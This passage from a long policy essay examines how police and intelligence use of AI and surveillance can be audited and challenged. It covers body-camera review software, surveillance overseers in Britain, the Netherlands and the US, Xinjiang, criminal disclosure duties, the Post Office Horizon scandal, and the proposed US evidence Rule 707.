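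Cardoso reports that Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology, and pointed out that criminals do not follow procurement rules. The objection is reasonable. Cardoso agrees that a new Act for each tool would be impractical and proposes one general framework instead. An audit right would fit well in such a framework because Parliament would have to pass it only once, it could cover tools that do not exist yet, and a force could start using a tool before its first audit.

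Relins and Birks go further and would pause the operational use of general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, until an independent body has enough evidence to approve particular uses. They doubt that anyone can yet measure the accuracy of free-form text well enough to call such a system safe. The body could also suspend an approval, because an update can change how a model behaves. They want it to be independent of the police, of suppliers, and of ministers who have promised savings from AI.

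A pause would prevent many honest errors, but it would also stop useful work such as searching large collections of documents. Approval alone would do less to prevent deliberate abuse. Copilot did roughly what the officer in *Gibson* asked, and testing its accuracy on neutral requests would not have revealed his intentions. A regulator that approves systems therefore also needs the power to examine how officers later use them.

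### AI that reviews police footage

Software can examine far more material than a human auditor. Suppose a program compares all 1,000 case files with the recordings behind them and flags 6 of the 10 slanted files and 5% of the honest ones, or about 50. A human auditor would then read about 56 files instead of 100, and each slanted file would have a 60% chance of reaching the auditor instead of 10%. The rates are invented, but they show why a mediocre program that checks every file could catch more slanted files than an excellent auditor who reads a tenth of the files. Like a human auditor, the program would still need the prompts to catch most slants.

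Body-camera footage is an obvious place to begin audits, because supervisors have time to watch only a little of it. In a 2017 study, researchers at Stanford University used a language model to analyse transcripts from 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California. They found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after allowing for factors such as the seriousness of the offence. The researchers were outsiders and published the result, but they depended on the police department for the footage.

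Jorgensen and colleagues held a small workshop that asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 police uses of AI. Most groups rated using AI to review body-camera footage for misconduct as medium risk. Participants liked that it added accountability without replacing an existing human check. But they pointed out that cameras are sometimes off and that bad officers may record selectively. They also worried that supervisors without time to watch the footage would rely too heavily on the software. Participants were recruited largely through a police programme on race, and the workshop did not test any software.

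A police force that reviews its own footage can set the program to flag swearing and ignore threats, exclude a favoured unit or quietly cancel the contract. In 2024 ProPublica reported that Seattle's police had dropped Truleo's review software after the officers' union objected. The officers had a fair concern about constant surveillance at work, and so do members of the public who appear in the footage. Both concerns are reasons to limit what the program searches for and who sees the results.

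The greater danger is that a dishonest force could use the program to find recordings that would embarrass it before anyone else asks for them, and then let them expire. An outside auditor should therefore hold copies of the footage, run the program, choose its settings and keep the results. The auditor should also watch a random sample of the footage the program did not flag, and investigate every unexplained gap in the recordings.

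## Overseers that a government can dismiss, underfund or keep uninformed

In a criminal case, the defendant sees at least part of the police file, and a lawyer can question the officer who wrote it. When an intelligence agency reads someone's emails, the surveillance usually doesn't lead to a charge, so no trial exposes a mistake. The person may never find out, and so has no reason to complain. Only a few judges, inspectors and politicians are allowed to read the files.

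Suppose, using invented figures, that an abuse has a 30% chance of coming to light through a defence lawyer, 20% through a complaint and 10% through an official overseer. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the abuse is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. In secret work, only the overseer's 10% remains, and it falls to zero if the government dismisses the overseer or the agency withholds the relevant record.

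### Britain's judicial commissioners

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British agency that wants to intercept someone's calls applies to a minister, who decides whether the interception is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the agency can start at once, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners.

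The judge sees the application and the minister's reasons, but the agency writes the application. Inspectors from the commissioner's office later visit the agency and can demand access to its systems.

A case involving MI5, the domestic security service, showed how much the judges depend on what the agency tells them. MI5 kept intercepted material on computer systems where it had lost proper control over copying and deletion. The judges could not tell this from its warrant applications, and routine inspections did not find it. MI5 told the commissioner in 2019, years after it had first identified the risk. The commissioner concluded that MI5's briefings to his judges were inconsistent with what it had long known. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014, and that the Home Office had failed to ask enough questions. A minister and a judge had examined each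 warrant, but both had relied on the same assurances from MI5.

### The two Dutch bodies

The Netherlands divides oversight between two bodies. The TIB, a committee of three with at least two former judges, reviews a minister's permission for hacking or interception before the agency can use it, and its decision is binding. It works from the agency's written request and can ask questions, but cannot search the agency's systems. The CTIVD reviews operations afterwards. Its staff can search the systems and question employees, so they can find operations that the agency never described in a request.

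In 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the agencies to delete five bulk datasets, mostly about people the agencies had no interest in. A temporary law in force since July 2024 lets the agencies keep such datasets for longer, subject to repeated approval. For operations against hostile foreign hackers, it also replaces some of the TIB's prior checks with CTIVD supervision during the operation. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in protest while the law was still a bill.

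The agencies' complaint was reasonable, since foreign hackers can change servers faster than a committee can approve a new request. The law also lets the CTIVD stop an operation under way, which is an improvement. But ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court, and an operation can do harm before the CTIVD notices it.

### The American surveillance court

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The messages of Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases. The FBI receives part of the collection, and its staff can search that part for a particular American's name, phone number or email address.

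The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise the collection for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose members are serving federal judges, approves the rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it, but not each target or search. Outside lawyers now take part in every yearly review, so the judges hear arguments from outside the government too.

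The judges do not search FBI systems themselves. Since 2024, an FBI supervisor or lawyer has had to approve each search for information about an American in advance. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then audit the search within 180 days and must report any breach they find to the court. The procedure is demanding, but the division and the FBI both answer to the attorney general, so the court relies on an internal overseer for most of what it knows about FBI searches.

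### What the compliance reports found

These reports have exposed serious abuse. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 auditors also found over 60,000 mislabeled searches, and in more than 90% of them staff had searched for an American without marking the person as one. The FBI once reported that over three months it had made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

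Auditors noticed the rise in improper searches in about 2016. The court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution, yet large-scale violations continued into 2021. The FBI then stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, required lawyers to approve large batches of searches and made staff write out their reasons for searching. The number of searches fell sharply, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence.

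| Year | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The court's opinions also record fewer violations. The share of audited searches that broke the rules was 1.8% in the April 2023 opinion, 4.2% in April 2024, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) reports the latest figure as 171 of 19,364 searches, though at one field office it was 46 of 396. Separate audits of 4,732 searches that staff had marked as concerning Americans found that only 31 broke the rules.

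A lower total does not by itself mean better conduct. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they feared that colleagues were avoiding searches they should make, which could cause the FBI to miss a threat. The total also includes only what the FBI records as a search.

### The searches nobody counted

The FBI's main system had a filter that let users choose a case, see who had been in contact with a foreign target, and select one of those people to read their messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department concluded that each selection was a new search of the raw data rather than a way of sorting earlier results. These searches had not gone through the usual checks. The department had no historical data to test whether they were lawful, and the FBI switched the filter off on the department's instructions.

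The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme, says the FBI had neither counted nor tracked these searches. Nobody can say how many there were or how many were improper, which makes the low violation rate hard to interpret. If there were 1,000 and 200 were improper, for example, adding them to the 4,732 audited searches would raise the violation rate from 0.7% to 4%.

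The inspector general's review could not fill this gap, because it relied on the Justice Department's judgements about which searches were lawful. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and the FBI was absorbing it into another division. An earlier inquiry, in 2020, shows the value of checking the original files. The inspector general took a random sample of 29 FBI wiretap applications under another part of the surveillance law. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reported problems with all 29. For four of them, the FBI could not find the supporting file.

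AI could make uncounted searches more common. An AI assistant might search the raw data for information about dozens of people to answer one question from an analyst. The database itself should therefore log every retrieval, whatever program requested it. The surveillance court already requires the government to report promptly if the National Security Agency (NSA) drops its rule that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before it leaves the agency.

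### A ruling the public cannot read

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion on Section 702, but the opinion is still secret. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee and a longstanding critic of the programme, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman had asked the government to publish it by 15 May, but the government did not. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the court found the FBI, the NSA and the CIA using tools like the FBI's filter. If so, the published search totals are incomplete.

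Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement. Most of the public would have to judge the proposal without knowing what the court found.

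### *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*

The European Court of Human Rights set minimum requirements for bulk interception in May 2021. The case concerned an earlier British law that let a minister alone authorise the collection of huge volumes of communications, which analysts then searched. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with safeguards from start to finish.

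A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must approve the interception at the outset. The agency must tell that body what kinds of search terms it will use. Before using a term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, the agency must record its reasons and obtain separate internal approval. Another independent body must supervise the operation, and the agency must keep detailed records at every stage to make this possible. Anyone who suspects surveillance must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy the data. They should not need official notice that they were a target.

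Britain's old law failed because no independent body approved the warrants, applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and search terms linked to individuals needed no prior internal approval. By then, Parliament had introduced the judicial commissioners, which dealt with the first problem.

The judgment's weakest requirement is internal approval for searches on individuals, because a dishonest agency can approve its own abuse. The requirement to keep detailed records is more useful against such an agency, if the supervisor can read the records without waiting for a summary.

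### Dismissals in Washington

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes and can demand agency records. In 2023 its three Democratic members recommended requiring the FBI to get the surveillance court's approval before searching for information about Americans. Its two Republican members disagreed.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, members of the US civil liberties oversight board, asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that the White House dismissed them when they refused. It also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. This left only the Republican Beth Williams on the five-seat board, which needs three members for a quorum.

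In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten were illegal. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported. An appeals court suspended his ruling on 1 July, and in October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

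Whatever the final ruling, the dismissals had already changed the board's work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) appeared that April as a staff report, with Williams as the only member and no vote by a full board. It found that FBI compliance was high and that the reforms seemed to be working. The surveillance court and the inspector general agreed, which is a reason to take its findings seriously. The report also disclosed that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects had risen from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. No member who had supported court approval remained on the board to ask why the number had risen.

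Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, on 24 January 2025. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The Justice Department's inspector general was not dismissed. His office, which he has since left, published its review of FBI searches that October.

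A government can also weaken its overseers by withholding money. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the inspectors general, and the website that collects their reports went offline. The office later released some of the money.

### Europol's data and the new law

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies use personal data, was much harder to dismiss. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove the supervisor, at the request of another EU institution. Governments that disliked one of the supervisor's orders had to change the law instead.

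National police forces had sent Europol, the EU's police agency, enormous datasets that included people with no known link to crime. In 2020 the EU's data protection supervisor warned Europol that it was keeping this data unlawfully. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to delete any new dataset after six months unless it had determined whose data it could lawfully keep. Europol had a year to do this for data it already held.

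Europol replied that complex investigations often take longer than six months and that national forces relied on its analysis. Before the year was up, the European Parliament and the member governments amended Europol's founding law. From June 2022 the amended law let Europol hold such data for longer, gave it a way to keep the old datasets, and allowed it to use personal data to develop algorithms. The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on old data, arguing that they retroactively undermined the order. In 2023 the court rejected the case without deciding that point, holding that the supervisor was not entitled to bring it. The supervisor appealed.

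Here, unlike in the American dismissals, elected politicians changed a rule in public after a debate, and the supervisor kept the job and could still criticise them. An overseer should not have a veto over legislation, but when a legislature undoes an order about past conduct, agencies learn that they can ignore a warning and wait for the law to allow what they are doing. A legislature could reduce this risk by applying the new rules only to data collected after they take effect.

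### The case for political control

Governments defend their power to dismiss overseers on democratic grounds. Voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and an official nobody can remove may obstruct the president's policies without answering to anyone. A new government may also inherit overseers chosen by its opponents. In the privacy board case, the Justice Department argued that Congress had given members no clear protection from dismissal, as MLex's *DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025) reported.

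The argument is strongest for officials who make policy. It is weaker for a board that mostly inspects and reports, because a president can reject its recommendations without dismissing anyone. Voters also cannot hold a president responsible for surveillance they don't know about. Democratic control needs some way to remove an incompetent overseer, but the person under investigation need not make that decision. In Britain, both houses of Parliament must approve the removal of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy.

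Governments also worry that oversight will cause leaks and delays. Section 702 information from the NSA contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, according to the privacy board's staff. Delays could lead to deaths, which is a good reason to let agencies act first in emergencies. But an agency can give a vetted inspector access to its logs without slowing an urgent operation.

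### What protects an overseer

The table compares five overseers.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Access to agency systems | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister, on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges | Parliament, with narrow exceptions | Direct | Prime minister can leave out sensitive parts |
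| US surveillance court | Chief justice | Congress, by impeaching a judge | None; relies on filings | Executive decides what to declassify |
| US privacy board | President, with Senate approval | President, in practice since 2025 | Can demand records | Board, except for classified material |
| Dutch CTIVD | Cabinet, after parliament nominates | Cabinet, on grounds set by law | Direct | CTIVD, except for classified material |
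| European Data Protection Supervisor | European Parliament and member governments | EU Court of Justice | Direct | Supervisor |

Nobody has tested these features in an experiment, so the evidence comes from cases, and it is strongest for direct access. Job security did not help British judges or the American surveillance court discover what MI5 and the FBI had left out of their submissions. The factory audits in Gujarat also support direct access, because engineers there took their own readings instead of trusting the auditors' figures.

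Protection from removal also matters, but its strength depends on how the law is worded. A duty to give notice did not protect the American inspectors general, because a president can give notice and still dismiss whomever he likes. A law that allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity, and leaves the decision to a court or a large parliamentary majority, would be harder to get around. The surveillance court's judges have repeatedly criticised the FBI since 2018 and remained judges. That is consistent with protection working, though it does not prove that a less secure judge would have kept quiet.

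When several parties appoint an overseer, it is harder to choose a loyalist, but there is little direct evidence that this changes what overseers find. If parliament set the overseer's budget for several years at a time, a minister could not quietly cut its staff. Britain's commissioner lacks this protection because the Home Secretary, who also signs many of the warrants, provides the office's staff and resources.

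An overseer's power to publish helps only if the agency it oversees cannot delay publication indefinitely. The government released the surveillance court's March 2025 opinion after six months, and had still not released the 2026 opinion after eight months. A law could require a public summary within 60 days and let a judge settle disputes about its wording. The overseer could then warn the public even if the government dismissed it soon afterwards.

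### Police AI in Xinjiang

All these protections depend on a court or parliament that can oppose the agency. In China's Xinjiang region, where police have used AI to help select people for mass detention, the Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors, courts and inspectors.

Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with it. The app prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using unusually large amounts of electricity or avoiding the front door. Documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials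 sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and placed another 706 under criminal detention.

China's government says the camps provided vocational training to counter extremism and has called the leaked documents fabricated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

The app kept detailed records and scored officers on how well they completed their tasks. Logs and supervision can therefore make abuse more efficient when the people reading the logs want the abuse to continue. In the deterrence model, r and k may be close to 1 while a, the probability that anyone punishes the abuse, is close to 0.

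The remaining safeguards come mostly from outside the country. Employees can leak documents, researchers can examine copies of the software, and former detainees and relatives abroad can describe what happened. Foreign governments can restrict sales to the police, as the United States did in 2019 when it put Xinjiang police bodies and several Chinese surveillance companies on a trade blacklist. These measures can preserve evidence and raise costs, but they came after the mass detentions had begun and did not free the people in the camps.

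A country that still has independent courts can limit the data its agencies collect and have them delete what they no longer need. This precaution does not depend on the courts staying independent, because even a later government that dismissed every overseer could not search data that no longer existed.

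## Disclosure and challenge in court

In a criminal trial, people who do not work for the police examine the police account. The prosecution hands over its evidence and certain other material, the defence looks for faults, and the judge can keep unreliable or unfairly obtained evidence from the jury. The defence and the judge both depend on what the prosecution hands over. In the deterrence model, a good defence lawyer raises v, the probability that an outsider sees and recognises an abuse, and a judge who excludes the evidence reduces B, the benefit of the abuse.

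### The American and English duties

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted the killing. The US Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates the Constitution if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later rulings require prosecutors to find out what the police know, so a detective's failure to hand over a file does not excuse them. But evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Before trial, the prosecutor alone judges whether evidence the defence has not seen meets that test.

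The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 sets a lower threshold for disclosure in England and Wales. Prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably be thought capable of undermining their case or helping the accused. The police must record and keep relevant material, and list what the prosecution does not plan to use. If the defence thinks something is missing, it can ask a judge to order disclosure, but it must first set out its own case in writing.

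Under both systems, AI material reaches the defence only if someone on the other side recognises that it could help. An officer who asked a chatbot for a harsher statement has a reason not to list the prompt. Some American states instead give the defence most of the prosecution's file. Texas did so in 2013 with a law named after Michael Morton, whose prosecutor had hidden evidence pointing to someone else as the killer. This approach doesn't help the defence if the police leave the AI material out of the file.

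Neither duty mentions AI. To be useful against a dishonest operator, each would have to cover at least five things.

| Material | What the defence could learn from it | How the duty can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that someone used AI | That software wrote or selected part of the evidence | The police do not tell the prosecutor |
| Prompts | Whether an officer asked for a slanted result | The program does not store them |
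| Drafts, including rejected ones | What the software invented and what the officer changed | The program deletes them |
| Version and settings | How an expert could repeat the test | Only the supplier knows them |
| Error rates | How often such results are wrong in similar conditions | Nobody has measured them |

An error rate is useful only with an explanation of how it was measured. ShotSpotter advertises 97% accuracy for its gunshot detectors, a figure the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examines in comments that U.S. Courts published for a January 2026 hearing. The company reaches that figure by counting every alert as real gunfire unless a police customer reports a mistake.

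The same five items matter when prosecutors use AI to search seized phones for material they should disclose. A search that leaves out the right word can miss a message that would help the defence, so the defence needs to see the search instructions too.

### Face matches the defence never heard about

In 2024 *The Washington Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in which American police had used face recognition. Officers often left it out of their reports, writing for example that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means". The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention it in writing. A defence lawyer who reads such a report has no reason to ask whether police used face recognition.

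Face recognition software finds people who look like the culprit, so a witness who later views a line-up may pick out an innocent lookalike. Police forces usually say that a face match is only a lead and that the witness's identification is the real evidence, but the match can make that identification less reliable. The defence can't argue this to a jury unless it knows how the suspect came to be in the line-up.

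Willie Lynch, a defendant in Florida, could not get the evidence he needed to challenge a face-recognition match. In 2015 undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine and photographed the seller with a phone. A face-recognition search returned several candidates, including Lynch, who said the police had the wrong man. The system gave each candidate a star rating, but the analyst did not know how many stars were possible, according to the ACLU. The defence learned of the search late and never received the other candidates' photographs. A jury, which could compare the seller's picture with Lynch, convicted him, and he received eight years in prison. In 2018 an appeals court rejected his *Brady* claim, partly because he could not show that the other candidates looked like him, which would have required their photographs.

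In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about a facial recognition search. Police investigating a robbery had sent an image to New York analysts, who suggested Francisco Arteaga, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argued in the case that prosecutors had to disclose every step of the search, including the original photograph, any editing, the database and the algorithm. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the court's finding that it could not "reasonably conclude without the discovery" whether the evidence would help the defendant. This approach is better than requiring defendants to prove what is in a file they have never seen.

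The police cannot disclose information they do not have, even under a court order. The ACLU sued Detroit over a wrongful arrest that followed a false face match. Five witnesses answered questions on the police department's behalf, but the ACLU never learned which version of the software had been used. One analyst could only assume that the number under each photograph was a confidence score. A defendant can therefore end up in the same position as Lynch even if nobody has hidden anything. To prevent this, police forces should have to save the software version, the settings and the full list of candidates at the time of each search.

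### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office scandal in Britain is the fullest example of one body owning a computer system, investigating people with it and prosecuting them on its results, although it did not involve AI. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. When a branch held less money than Horizon calculated, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference. The Post Office's own investigators questioned people about these shortfalls, and its lawyers prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

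A public inquiry, which published its first findings in July 2025, estimated that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, and public prosecutors brought most of the others.

Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls, and the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of some of them. In 2010 their staff met to discuss a bug that made branch accounts wrong. According to a note of the meeting, the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The inquiry heard that a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu report on the bug a few days before Seema Misra's trial that October. He denied having known about it. Misra's lawyers, who were arguing that Horizon was unreliable, did not get the report. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was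 pregnant.

In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had given evidence for the prosecution without mentioning bugs he knew about in the Horizon computer system, and that this put the Post Office in breach of its disclosure duties. The following month Clarke recorded a report that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. Until 2020, the Post Office did not give Clarke's advice on Jenkins to the people appealing against their convictions.

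The criminal courts did not uncover all this, although defendants had complained about Horizon from the start. The breakthrough came in a civil claim by 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, who asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office's lawyers first questioned whether the log existed, then called it a red herring, and also argued that the Post Office did not control it, but the claimants eventually got it. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

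In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions, because separate appeals would have taken years.

### The presumption that computers work

A change in the rules of evidence had helped the Post Office. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical as computers spread. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, while the Post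 Office and Fujitsu held the records of faults.

The presumption saves time in ordinary cases, since a court would gain little from checking the clock on every phone. The old rule was not a strong safeguard, because a certificate from the operator would usually satisfy it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption, and suggested excluding routine material such as text messages and digital photographs from the reform.

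A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed a sensible middle course in 2020. Anyone relying on a disputed system would first disclose its list of known errors, security audits and record of changes. They would have to prove the system reliable only if these records raised a real doubt. This rule would have forced the Post Office to disclose the error log at the start. It would work less well for a chatbot, because a language model can invent a threat without any bug, and Copilot was working normally when an officer used it to slant the victim's statement in *Gibson*. In such cases, a court would also need the prompts and the recording of the interview.

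### *State v. Pickett*

A supplier may refuse to let the defence examine its software even when the prosecution openly relies on it. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in 2017. The DNA program TrueAllele linked him to items officers had recovered. His lawyers asked for the program's source code so that an expert could check it for mistakes.

TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, replied that the code was a trade secret that a competitor could copy. It also argued that many studies had shown the program to be reliable, and that testing it was more informative than reading its 170,000 lines of code. The company offered a supervised inspection at which the expert could take only handwritten notes, and wanted the defence to accept liability of $1 million if the code leaked.

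In February 2021 a state appeals court ordered access to the program's code, on terms the trial judge would set to protect the company's secrets. The court reasoned that studies of a method cannot show that programmers coded it correctly, and noted that experts had found errors in other DNA programs after gaining access to their code. It was also concerned that people connected with the company had taken part in many of the studies.

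The company was right that the defence should be able to test the program as well as read it. But the company had no good reason to set the conditions of the inspection, because judges regularly protect trade secrets in commercial disputes. The ruling binds only New Jersey courts, and a California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in 2015. Source code would explain little about why a chatbot wrote a particular sentence. The defence would learn more from the prompts and from running the same version of it many times on the same interview.

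### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, experts must show that their methods are reliable. Police may be able to avoid this test with AI by calling an officer who ran the program and knows nothing about how it works. A judicial committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised text. The rule would cover evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", that a party offers without an expert, and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The party would have to establish that the evidence:

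- will help the judge or jury;
- has "sufficient facts or data" behind it;
- comes from "reliable principles and methods";
- applies those principles and methods reliably to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert, although in "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. The draft's explanatory note also tells judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. This guidance would be the most useful part against a dishonest operator, because police who chose software that saves no drafts would risk having the evidence excluded.

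In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new text of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by the group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

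The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the original proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In a letter in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the department argues that courts have handled machine output for years, that supporters can point to only a handful of cases, and that the rule would make trials more complex and expensive.

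A New York case in the same agenda book partly supports the department. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a financial expert had checked his calculations with Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried Copilot himself, got a different figure each time he repeated a question, and found the expert's calculations unreliable without needing a new rule. But in *Weber* there was an expert to question, and the proposed rule covers cases without one. The small number of known cases is also weak evidence that the problem is rare, because NACDL reports that prosecutors sometimes do not disclose the tools that police used to find a suspect.

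Some supporters of the rule's aim think it could backfire. NACDL fears that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage prosecutors to save money by not calling one. The ACLU wants an expert in every case because nobody can cross-examine a seller's marketing material. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the reply of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this". The revised text largely addresses the objection by normally requiring an expert.

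### Statements that an officer writes with AI and signs

Rule 707 probably would not apply to a statement like the one in *Gibson*, because the rule covers AI output that resembles expert opinion, such as a face match. A sentence reporting that a man threatened to come back with a knife is ordinary factual evidence that an officer or witness can give without expertise. Once an officer has signed a report as his own account, the prosecution can also argue that it is offering his evidence and not the software's.

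Most police reports would also fall outside the rule because prosecutors in federal criminal trials generally cannot use them against the defendant in place of the officer's testimony. The officer testifies in person instead, perhaps after rereading the report. The report has more influence earlier, when a prosecutor decides on charges or a judge considers a warrant or bail. The federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to those decisions, or to sentencing. Resch warns that mistakes in AI-written reports can affect every later stage of a prosecution.

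Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He points out that no American rule squarely prevents an officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty. He would treat AI output that a witness repeats in court as hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That seems more like a reason to exclude the output than to admit it. But Bellin's rule would not cover an officer who presents the chatbot's words as his own, so the defence would still need the drafts and prompts.

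The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who says a recording is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it is. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. The first step would prevent defendants from forcing a long inquiry just by claiming that a recording is a deepfake. But a defendant may need the original file to produce that evidence, and the police may have it. A judge should be able to order the police to hand over the original before deciding whether the defendant has presented enough evidence.

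### Footage in police hands

AI that describes police video would give the defence more to check. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 publicly released body-camera recordings from British police, 118 minutes in all. Each system listed events, such as an officer handcuffing someone, and transcribed the speech. The researchers measured how many of the listed events the footage did not support, and how much speech each system missed or attributed to the wrong speaker.

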